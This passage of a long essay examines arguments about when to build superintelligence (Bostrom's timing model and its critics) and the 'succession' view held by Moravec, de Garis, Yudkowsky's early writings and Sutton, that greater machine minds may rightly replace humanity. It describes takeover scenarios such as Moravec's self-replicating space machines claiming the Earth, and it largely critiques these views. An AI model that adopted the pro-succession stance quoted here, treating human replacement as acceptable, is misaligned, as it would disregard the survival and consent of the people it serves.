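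Some people alive today might live to see the technology. Bostrom thought forecasters had such a poor record that nobody could safely put the chance below 1%. Those people might gain billions of years of life with greatly expanded abilities, so even a small chance could outweigh every other consideration. Someone with a person-affecting view must therefore weigh the risk that people die of old age first against the risk that the technology kills them all. On that view, a year's delay was justified if it cut the second risk by more than 0.9 percentage points. A total utilitarian would accept the same delay for a ten-millionth of a point, so the two camps could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about what to do.

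### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in 2026, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom answered that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it, and he put the current death toll at 170,000 people a day.

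He began with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he supposed, people have forty years left on average. With it they have 1,400, unless it kills them all, which happens with probability *x*. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would extend the forty years only to sixty, the limit drops to 33%.

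Very few people who want to slow down want to wait forever, so his next model is more useful. It allows for a delay while researchers make the AI safer, and calculates the launch date that would give people alive now the most years of life. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait, all years of life equal | Best wait, future discounted by 3% a year | Best wait, discounted, with life twice as good after launch |
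| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

The 50% row is not far-fetched, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. At that probability, waiting for most of a decade is the best choice even in a model that ignores all future generations, if research makes steady progress.

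Nobody knows how quickly research will reduce the risk. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice in the first version of the model is to launch immediately at a 50% risk, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. Adding the 3% discount, a modest change in how much people care about the distant future, delays the best launch date by 29 years.

The model also overstates how many people would die during the wait. Bostrom turned an average of forty remaining years into a constant risk of dying of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only about 0.75% of the more than eight billion people alive. Children and young adults rarely die, and most people's risk comes late in life. If the risk of launching falls by 10% each year, the formula with 2.5% tells people to launch once that risk is about 19%. With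 0.75%, they should wait until it is about 6%. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, this lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The 0.75% figure is too low, however, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. A realistic wait is somewhere between the two, and well above 9.4 years.

The old and the young also have conflicting interests, which an average obscures. A ninety-year-old has roughly a one-in-six chance of dying within a year, while a ten-year-old in a rich country has about a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If both care only about themselves and the risk from AI is small, the child should want a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. The ninety-year-old should want the delay only if it cuts the risk by about sixteen percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is already smaller than that. Bostrom noted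 that the old, the sick and the poor gain the most from an early launch, and that policies that give extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor earlier dates.

He thought researchers would learn the most about safety once they had the actual system to study, so a pause of months or a few years at that point would be worth more than the same pause earlier. He therefore did not recommend simply going as fast as possible, and summed up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

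### What the critics said

Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He was working out what one reasonable view implied. His critics thought his conclusion depended almost entirely on that view, and that readers would remember the surgery analogy but forget that he had not endorsed the view behind it.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for parents favors an earlier one. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations.

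That is true, but people don't have to value future generations equally for the answer to change. Suppose someone thinks that losing all future generations would be only as bad as losing everyone alive today. Extinction is then about twice as bad as before, and the threshold for a year's delay falls from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.45. If she thinks losing future generations would be nine times as bad as losing everyone alive today, the threshold falls to about 0.09. Most people's concern for the future is vague, but it would have to be very weak to make no difference here.

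The comparison with surgery obscures the difference between one person's death and human extinction. A patient who dies on the operating table leaves behind children, friends and a world that carries on. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, similarly argues that people can partly make up for the risk of their own deaths by having children, but not for the risk of extinction.

Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the risk in his model could be taken as the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. The model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that plan, which suggests that life expectancy is a poor guide to which risks people should accept. Bostrom did not call a 97% risk acceptable. He said only that life expectancy rises if the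 risk is below that level.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was mainly concerned with consent. Surgeons ask their patients first, and Häggström complained that Bostrom had "not a word about consent". He conceded that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thought it reasonable to want a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Worley had been less demanding. In the FAQ, he urged anyone frightened of the Singularity not to block it but to help make the technology safe enough that they could go on living without it.

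Other commenters asked why people would need a superintelligence to live longer. Doctors could slow aging by other means, or cryonics might preserve the dying until someone could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. He thought cryonics might already work, but almost nobody signed up for it, and longevity medicine had advanced slowly. Narrower AI might speed that medicine up, which would give people some of the benefit of superintelligence without the risk. One commenter complained that Bostrom modeled the rate of safety research in detail but never estimated how likely this was.

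### Whether a pause would end

Even if waiting is right in principle, governments may do it badly. Bostrom listed many ways a pause could backfire. For instance, work might move to less cooperative states or into secret military programs, or chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leapt ahead dangerously once it ended. He also worried that a pause might never end. If the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, each new group may postpone the launch again.

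In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from the end of November, wolajacy (2026) gave a more drastic version of the argument. wolajacy argues that AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would scare them off for a long time, so now may be humanity's best chance to ever build a superintelligence. But if investors later returned, the pause would only have lasted longer than planned. On Bostrom's figures, an unplanned extra decade would do great harm to the old, though it would not deprive humanity of superintelligence forever.

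Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now opposes haste. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers say they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. They can hold this view and still care as much about the 150,000 deaths a day as Yudkowsky did in 2000, because if a superintelligence built now would almost certainly kill everyone, hurrying would save hardly any of those people.

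Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that people who value only their own survival should accept larger risks. An elderly head of state or company founder could therefore launch too early for everyone else, even if he judges his own chances correctly.

### Whether long lives would be boring

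All these calculations assume that people would want the extra centuries. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone who lived long enough would run out of reasons to go on. His example was a woman in a Karel Čapek play who had been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cared about anything.

Yudkowsky took up this worry in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002). He asked whether eternal life would be boring, whether people would ever run out of fun, and whether they would have to remove their own capacity for boredom. A character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* does something like this, altering his mind so that he can happily spend ages carving table legs.

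In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had hoped for something better than that or "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures". He wanted people to keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality. A child who has worked out tic-tac-toe and grown bored with it can move on to chess, and a mind that had exhausted chess could move on to games no human could follow. Williams's example is less worrying on this view, because the woman in the play lived for centuries with the mind of a 42-year-old. But growth brings back Vinge's worry that such a mind might eventually have little in common with the person who wanted to live.

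A simpler reply to the worry about boredom is that the chance someone might be bored at a thousand is no reason for them to die at eighty. In the future Worley describes, people who had had enough of life could choose to stop living.

Bostrom discussed a related view, which he called the "full cup", that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If that is right, the old have little to gain from superintelligence and the young have a lot to lose, so people should wait considerably longer. Bostrom suspected that the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cited a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If people value life that much when old and ill, they would probably value it at least as much if healthy.

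### Who would get them

The rich might get long lives first, or keep them for themselves. Yudkowsky had guessed that the Singularity would affect everyone alike, but medicine has usually spread less evenly. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them waited another decade or more. People generally conclude that the drugs should have reached Africa sooner, and few think that nobody should have had them in 1996.

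This reply works for a drug that others can learn to copy, but less well if a few people control the superintelligence that makes the drug. A LessWrong commenter called cousin_it argued that Bostrom had left out an outcome worse than extinction, in which powerful people make AI obedient to themselves and rule over everyone else forever. Another commenter answered that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work better. A third replied that some people enjoy dominating others whether or not they profit from it.

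Long life would make dictatorship more dangerous. Stalin, Mao and Franco all held power until they died, and their countries became less repressive afterwards. A ruler who controlled both a superintelligence and the cure for old age might never have a successor. People who want long lives for everyone therefore have a reason to settle who will control a superintelligence before anyone builds it, even if that takes a few years.

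## Moravec, de Garis and the wish to be succeeded by greater minds

People who wanted a superintelligence to end death needed humans to survive its arrival, but a few writers thought greater minds would be worth creating even if no humans survived. Gamma Pi's comparison of building AIs with having children reflects this view. The view's best-known source was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

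### Moravec and Minsky on machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described and welcomed a future in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that humans have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. It changes much faster than DNA and already holds far more information, but it has always depended on human brains. Moravec argued that once robots could do everything people do, including designing better robots, culture could continue without humans. He called such machines "the children of our minds" and thought humanity might then have produced "a worthy successor".

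On this view, most of what people are would survive. But the amount of information is a poor measure of what matters about a person, since a newborn baby has learned almost nothing and still matters a great deal.

In 1991 Moravec expected people to stay on Earth, in a kind of nature preserve that the machines would subsidize from space. By 1995 he was less hopeful about the preserve. *Superhumanism*, Platt's October 1995 profile in *Wired*, describes how he thought it would end. By about 2040, robots do every job better than people, and taxes on robot-run companies fund a pension for everyone from birth. Some companies move their factories and research into space, where minerals are plentiful and nobody enforces regulations. Then one of them goes out of business and leaves its research division running with no one in charge. The machines copy themselves, compete and improve until they have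 a use for the Earth. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

When Platt called this our demise, Moravec disagreed. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He added that robots curious about their origins might re-create human civilization in a simulation, which biological children are unlikely to do.

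Children, however, do not normally cause their parents' deaths. Moravec's story also undermines his claim that the robots would carry on what people cared about. He expected them to keep many human priorities because people had programmed their ancestors. But the machines that reached Earth would be the winners of a long, unsupervised competition for matter and energy, and any that gave up resources for the sake of human values would have been at a disadvantage. Their curiosity would offer people little protection either, just as biologists' interest in bacteria does not stop them from killing bacteria by the billion.

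Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, used Moravec's phrase "mind-children", but his starting point was life extension. Better health care had never raised the maximum human lifespan much beyond 115 years, so he thought people would have to replace their worn-out parts, eventually including the brain, and would turn themselves into machines by doing so. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace "us".

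Minsky also suspected that people were near their intellectual limits. He cited a review by Thomas Landauer of experiments on memory, in which nobody learned and retained more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day for a century would store

2 × 43,200 × 36,500 ≈ 3 billion bits,

which is less than a compact disc holds. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours could do about a year's thinking in half a minute. Minsky complained that traditional ethics treats individuals as the only things of value, and he wanted it to consider cultures and sciences too. Robots would inherit the Earth, he concluded, "but they will be our children", and people had to make sure that the long work of evolution did not end in "meaningless waste".

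Minsky's essay conflates two different futures. Most of it is about people who change themselves, but its ending would comfort people whom machines had replaced. A woman who gradually replaces her brain with better parts may survive, in which case nobody has succeeded her. If engineers instead build a new mind from scratch and she dies, she has gained nothing, and anyone who calls this a good outcome has to explain why.

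### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who built what he called artificial brains, thought it hardly mattered whether he became a greater mind or built one. If he grew into a mind the size of an asteroid, he reasoned, the original Hugo would be lost in it, so he might as well build such a mind and treat it as his child.

In *The Artilect War*, an early version of a book he published in 2005, de Garis (2001) called a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He expected the question of whether to build artilects to dominate the century's politics. "Cosmists" would want to build them, even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists.

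He tried to put numbers on what the Cosmists would be building. An asteroid-sized artilect might have 10<sup>40</sup> components, each switching in a femtosecond, or 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds. That gives 10<sup>55</sup> operations per second. By his estimate a human brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> per second, or roughly 10<sup>25</sup> in a lifetime, so the artilect could get through the equivalent of

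10<sup>55</sup> / 10<sup>25</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup>

human lives every second. To a Cosmist, he wrote, one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion people.

If we accept that figure, an artilect is worth 10<sup>24</sup> people. Only about 10<sup>10</sup> people exist, so a project that was certain to kill everyone would still be worthwhile if it had one chance in a hundred trillion of producing an artilect. But de Garis didn't explain why a machine's worth should depend on its speed, and an asteroid-sized machine that only calculated the digits of pi could be just as fast.

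He gave six arguments for Cosmism.

| De Garis's name for the argument | What it says |
| --- | --- |
| Big picture | Human lives are trivial on the scale of the universe, but an immortal artilect could be part of something larger |
| Scientific religion | Cosmism offers awe and purpose to people who know too much science to believe in older religions |
| Building artilect gods | Artilects would be so magnificent that people will devote their lives to creating them |
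| Human striving | Evolution made people curious, and a rich, bored world will need a great new goal |
| Economic momentum | So many jobs and fortunes will depend on AI products that hardly anyone could stop their development |
| Military momentum | Neither the United States nor China can afford to let the other build smarter weapons |

According to the arguments from momentum, artilects will be hard to prevent, but that is no reason to want them. The arguments about religion, gods and striving mostly explain why Cosmists would feel so strongly. De Garis was open about his own motive, comparing an artilect to a pyramid that would leave his mark after his death.

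De Garis thought the big-picture argument was the strongest, but it works against his conclusion. He wrote that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humanity died out, but then it wouldn't care about an artilect either. He also thought it almost certain that a vast number of other civilizations had already built artilects. If so, one more would make little difference on a cosmic scale, and humanity's refusal to build one could hardly be the "cosmic tragedy" he called it. And as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*, someone who thinks in billions of years should put safety ahead of speed.

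De Garis's most persuasive case for Cosmism is a story in which an extraterrestrial visits the Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. There will be no plants, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asked whether that would be a tragedy, and many people would say yes. But the bacteria had no plans or children they loved, and multicellular life didn't wipe them out. They still outweigh all the world's animals many times over. The story is therefore a good reason not to forbid greater minds forever, but it is a poor argument for letting them exterminate anybody.

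The Terrans' main argument is that nobody can predict how something as complex as an artilect would treat people. Artilects might kill humans as casually as humans swat mosquitoes. Cosmists could not calculate the risk, and the only way to eliminate it would be never to build artilects. De Garis expected Terrans to regard killing a few million Cosmists as self-defense if that would save billions of people. He also gave them a less rational reason, an inherited fear of anything suddenly unfamiliar. He didn't think merging with machines would keep the peace, because Terrans would hate the merged people too.

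De Garis expected a war that would kill billions, which he called "gigadeath". He got the figure by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon to the end of the twenty-first century. But no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so the trend had already ended when he wrote. He also assumed too readily that disagreement would lead to mass killing, since governments routinely stop people from building dangerous things by closing laboratories and arresting offenders.

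De Garis wrote, "So publicly I'm Terran", but privately he was a Cosmist. For about ten years he had presented both sides without choosing, until his friends called him a hypocrite. He didn't take extermination lightly. The Nazis had gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had a recurring nightmare in which artilects killed his descendants. But he kept building artificial brains because he thought dangerous ones were decades away and useful robots would come first. He wanted humanity to have the chance to stop the Cosmists before they got too far.

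At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked the audience to vote. He had expected about 10% to be Cosmists, but the first vote split roughly in half. He wondered whether people were choosing at random because the ideas were new to them, so he made the later talks more frightening and put the Terran case more strongly. The results still ranged between 40% and 60%. He concluded that people are conflicted about the question, and listeners told him they felt as torn as he did.

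These votes are weak evidence about the public. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are unusual, and de Garis gave no attendance figures. He also admitted that he had chosen the names to favor the Cosmists. And he expected the outcome to arrive after most of his listeners had died, so they could vote for it without having to live with it. Minsky polled his listeners informally too, and at least three-quarters seemed to think that human lives were already too long. He found this worrying, and asked whether people who felt they had little to lose might be dangerous.

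### The Shiva-Singularity

Yudkowsky went further than de Garis in one passage of the *Principles*. He asked readers to suppose they knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including every Singularitarian. He named this the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought it might still be a goal all of humanity could share. Dying "in the creation of something better" seemed to him much less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. But he much preferred endless growth for everyone. He also thought people became more confident futurists once they had faced the possibility of extermination openly.

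If a war was about to kill everyone anyway, Yudkowsky had a point, because leaving something good behind would be better than leaving nothing. His comparison with old age is much weaker. When an old woman dies, her grandchildren live on, which is a large part of why her death may not seem pointless, but the Shiva-Singularity would kill the grandchildren too. Yudkowsky also wrote "something better" when his argument supported only "something more intelligent", and he later changed his mind about the whole project because of that difference.

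### Whether replacement could be a gain

These writers had different temperaments, but they relied on roughly the same argument:

1. Value lies in minds and what they do, whatever species they belong to.
2. Greater minds hold more value than lesser ones.
3. A world of greater minds can therefore be better than a human world, even with no humans in it.
4. So people should be willing to let such minds replace them.

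The claim about species is the most plausible. It would be wrong to torture a friendly alien, whatever its DNA. But particular people can still matter. A mother may believe that all children are equally valuable and still refuse to exchange her son for a more gifted boy. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have some reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something more valuable. That reason surely applies to everyone alive if it applies to an old building.

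The second premise sounds odd when applied to humans, since few people think a physicist's life is worth more than a bus driver's. Its defenders can answer that differences between humans are tiny, and that most people rank a human above a mouse. That is fair, but people may rank humans higher because humans can feel and care about more things. Nobody would save a chess program from a fire before a person, even though the program beats everyone at chess.

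Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that anyone has to be replaced. If humans have any value, a world with both humans and greater minds is better than one with only the greater minds. Keeping humans would also take few resources. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's light, so machines could leave that share to humans and still have almost all of it. The argument can therefore support taking some risk to create greater minds, but it gives no reason to welcome human extinction unless humans and greater minds can't coexist.

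### Whether the successors would be conscious

If the successors felt nothing, the universe would be full of clever activity that nobody enjoyed. Bostrom later compared such a future to a Disneyland without children.

Minsky dismissed the worry that machines might lack consciousness. He thought philosophers who denied that machines could be conscious were assuming a "magical spark" with no detectable properties. To him, understanding something meant having several ways to represent it, so that when one fails the mind can switch to another. He wrote that anyone who saw a machine do this would certainly think it was conscious. That may be true, but people also feel sorry for toy robots, so their impression would be weak evidence that the machine was conscious.

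Moravec had a better argument. In high school he had asked a skeptical classmate to imagine replacing human neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and to say when the person would stop being human. In 1991 he turned this into an imagined operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, simulates it on a computer and adjusts the simulation until its signals match those of the tissue. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon removes that layer and moves on to the next, continuing until the skull is empty without the patient ever losing their train of thought.

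This is a good reason to think that a computer could be conscious, but it applies only to machines that copy what a brain does in great detail. The operation doesn't help anyone find out whether a machine that reached the same answers in an entirely different way would have experiences.

According to Platt, Moravec fell back on the argument that if a robot seems conscious and says it is, nobody can prove that it isn't. But nobody can prove that it is, either. Given that doubt, it makes sense to be kind to a robot, since kindness requires little sacrifice, but to wait rather than give up the Earth for the robot's sake.

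### Whether their goals would be worth anything

A successor could be conscious and still be miserable, or spend eternity on something worthless. De Garis measures a mind's worth by counting its operations, so by his measure an asteroid-sized machine that makes paperclips is worth as much as one of the same size that composes music as well as Beethoven did.

Some people hoped that greater minds would keep each other in check. A Foresight Institute post expresses hope for a great diversity of "mega minds" that compete politely and hold each other to account, and it credits Moravec's book with the most influential account of this way of thinking. Anissimov objected that a huge range of possible intelligent beings would not care at all if people extended a hand to them. Competition among several such minds might keep any one of them from ruling, but it wouldn't make them care about anything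 good, just as competing companies can all pollute the same river.

De Garis would have said that people are in no position to judge what an artilect creates. He wrote that asking humans to recognize it would be like asking a mouse to study Einstein's general theory of relativity. But if people can't understand the artilects' equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth, they also can't understand any evidence that artilects will compose it, so de Garis couldn't know that artilects would create anything worth having.

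### Whether anyone may choose this for others

A person may give up her own life for her children, but not her neighbor's, even if her children are unusually promising. The Cosmists' choice would involve other people's lives as well as their own, and by de Garis's own figures, about half of a sympathetic audience rejected it.

When Platt asked about people who didn't want this kind of progress, Moravec gave two conflicting answers. He said that progress is "inflicted on people", as evolution is, and that they would get used to it. He also said that everyone would have a choice, because the robots would be sold on the market and people would decide whether to buy one that cleans, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that seems to love them. But these purchases don't give people a choice about human extinction, since someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom hasn't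 agreed to it and someone who refuses to buy one faces the same future.

The Cosmists' best reply is that a ban would impose a choice too. It would frustrate people who longed to build greater minds, and it would prevent those minds from existing, which de Garis called "deicide", or god killing. But an artilect that nobody builds can't be harmed. People could also lift a ban later, whereas they couldn't undo an extinction.

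### Sutton and the succession argument since 2025

The most eminent advocate of succession today is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it. In an interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He reasoned that no government or consensus runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

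Patel accepted all four, but the first is weaker than it looks, because countries have agreed to ban things without a world government. Even if succession is inevitable, it isn't necessarily good. Sutton acknowledged that it could turn out well or badly, and he gave separate reasons to welcome it. He described four stages of the universe: dust, stars, life and designed beings. He said that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand how designed minds work and can therefore change them in different ways. He thought people should be proud to bring about the fourth stage and could choose whether to see the machines as offspring or as strangers.

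By that standard, today's AI hardly counts as designed, because developers only partly understand the networks they train. In this respect, developers resemble parents about as much as they resemble engineers.

Patel's main objection was that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be very reluctant to hand over power to it. When Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the current situation was "pretty bad", Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop people from bringing up their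 children well.

Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it. He also warned against feeling entitled because we were here first, but it isn't especially greedy to want to go on living.

Sutton has made the same case elsewhere. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he wrote that people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If these systems are conscious, this is a serious point. It is a reason not to build them before anyone knows how to treat them, but it doesn't oblige people to make way for them.

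Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, reached a similar conclusion from physics. Its founders, who included the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the universe favors systems that capture and use more energy, so people should help intelligence grow and spread. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Many of their followers mainly wanted faster economic growth and less regulation. The argument from physics is poor, because the fact that nature tends toward something doesn't give people a reason to promote it.

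Daniel Faggella, an interviewer who writes about AI, adds a condition that accelerationists usually leave out. He wants AI to be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, his interview with Sutton, is the second in a series on how to define and create such a mind. Faggella wants the successor to be conscious and to keep developing, and he opposes a careless race to build it. These conditions answer the worst objections in principle, but in practice nobody has a test for consciousness in a machine, and an AI that wanted power would have every reason to seem worthy. The critic Émile Torres calls such views "pro-extinctionist" and argues that even people who merely wouldn't mind being replaced are, in practice, helping to bring it about.

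Arena's *The Silicon Man*, a recent magazine essay, claims that building superintelligence may be the meaning of human life. It begins with Elon Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 that it increasingly looked as though they were. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. The essay proposes that bringing about superintelligence could be humanity's purpose in the way that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's beak.

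But finches have beaks that can crack nuts because birds with such beaks left more descendants. No human ancestor left more descendants by building a superintelligence, so human brains don't have that purpose in the same sense. The essay also concedes that having a purpose isn't enough. In an example it borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, people discover that aliens bred them for food, which would explain why humans exist but wouldn't inspire anyone. So the purpose has to be a good one, and whether it is depends on what the superintelligence does. For this the essay relies on the hope that greater minds will find whatever meaning the universe has, much as Yudkowsky hoped in 1996.

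It does have one answer that Moravec lacked. Companies train today's AI on an enormous amount of human writing, so the successors may be less alien than people once feared. This is a reason for hope, though a mind can know all about human values without sharing them. It may also be temporary, since Sutton expects future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, because that will make it much more powerful. If he is right, the successors he wants people to be proud of will inherit less from humanity than today's AI does.

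Moravec's phrase "mind children" is still in use. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party whose host addressed a table of people who worked in AI. According to one guest's paraphrase, he said how amazing it was that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload themselves instead. Nobody can upload a person yet.

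## What outsiders said the real motives were

Many critics think that people who want superintelligence have motives they don't mention and may not notice, such as a need for religion, a fear of dying, a wish to be important or a political program. The Extropians accused each other of some of these motives before most scholars had heard of the group.

### The "Singularity-worship" dispute

In late 1996 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked with Bostrom, complained of far too much "singularity-worship" on the Extropians list. He wrote that many members thought the Singularity was inevitable, easy and "Destiny itself", though this belief had no better support than the Marxist belief in an inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. Forste (1996) agreed in *Singularity-worship*, and referred to "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". (Many American evangelicals believe that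 Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture.) Forste added that nobody agreed on what the Singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good.

Critics on the list also wrote that "there is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky answered the same day. He could see why his posts looked like "religious ecstasy", but he said his views did not come from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". They came partly from reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and realizing that he would never match its author. He reasoned that if he could barely comprehend the work of a smarter human, nobody could comprehend a mind far beyond any human's. He also didn't see how anyone could call him passive when he wanted people to create such minds as soon as possible.

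Yudkowsky added the next day that "The Powers will be ethical" might sound worshipful, but that he had 20 kilobytes of reasoning about goals behind it. "Is this statement now sufficiently atheist for you?" he asked. Damien Sullivan, the subscriber who signed as Twirlip, remained "highly unconvinced". He pointed out that Yudkowsky didn't know what the meaning of life was, yet assumed that a Power that found it would be ethical. This was a good objection, and Sullivan didn't need a theory about why Yudkowsky held the belief to make it.

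The charge that the Singularity made people passive was easier to check. Peter McCluskey wrote that he found the idea one of the most powerful motivators possible. The more sudden the change, the easier he found it to imagine one person determining whether the machines were friendly or hostile. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would react the other way, because so much responsibility would frighten them. McCluskey also admitted that the idea made him more complacent about cryonics research. Eugene Leitl replied that this complacency was already harmful, since the Singularity might come late and McCluskey would then need a decent method of preservation on his deathbed.

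In August 1997, in a thread titled "Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0", Yudkowsky conceded that the idea could make people passive and asked how to present it better. Sandberg suggested telling people that their choices would help decide what kind of Singularity they got.

Yudkowsky later made this a rule in the "Ultratechnology" section of the *Principles*, which defines the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about with technology. He classed something done by pressing a button as technology, something done by chanting a spell as magic, and something that will happen whatever people do as destiny, and said Singularitarians were not working for destiny. They could have religious motives, provided that these didn't affect the engineering. He said anyone who really wanted to bring about Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist".

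The rule counters the claim that Singularitarians just wait for a miracle, but not the claim that their motives are religious, because Yudkowsky explicitly allowed religious motives. In the same essay he described something close to a devotional exercise. He wrote that when people picture the most intelligent being they can, they start to reshape themselves "in that entity's image".

### Noble and Geraci on religion

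In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the religious motive to a thousand-year Western tradition of people who hoped that knowledge and invention would recover what humanity had lost in Eden. *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, a blog post about religion and software, quotes him as saying that he meant this "literally and historically". In the book's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", he found a longing for godlike, disembodied intelligence in pioneers including George Boole, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing.

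Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that Noble may have reversed cause and effect. In its account, people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian culture they took care to show that religion approved because their neighbors might otherwise suspect them of worldliness or even magic. This explanation is plausible for medieval monks but less so for Moravec, who had no need to please a church and risked looking foolish to other engineers when he talked about immortality.

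Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more specific comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), which listed three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found all three features in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, with uploading in place of resurrection. For a book of the same title, he also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life.

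The resemblance is real but weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any ambitious plan to improve life has these features. The doctors who eradicated smallpox were unhappy with the world, wanted a new one without the disease, and changed people's bodies so they could live in it safely. A parallel is stronger evidence when it includes details the plan didn't require. Noreen Herzfeld, whose work Geraci and Robinson discuss, noted that the people promising a digital afterlife were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

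Some of the links to religion are direct. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, reports that the futurist John Smart often compared his forecast of a "global brain" to the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected humanity to unite with God. The ancestor that transhumanists chose for themselves was also religious. In his history of the movement, Bostrom quotes Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), in which God tells man that he has no fixed form and must shape himself.

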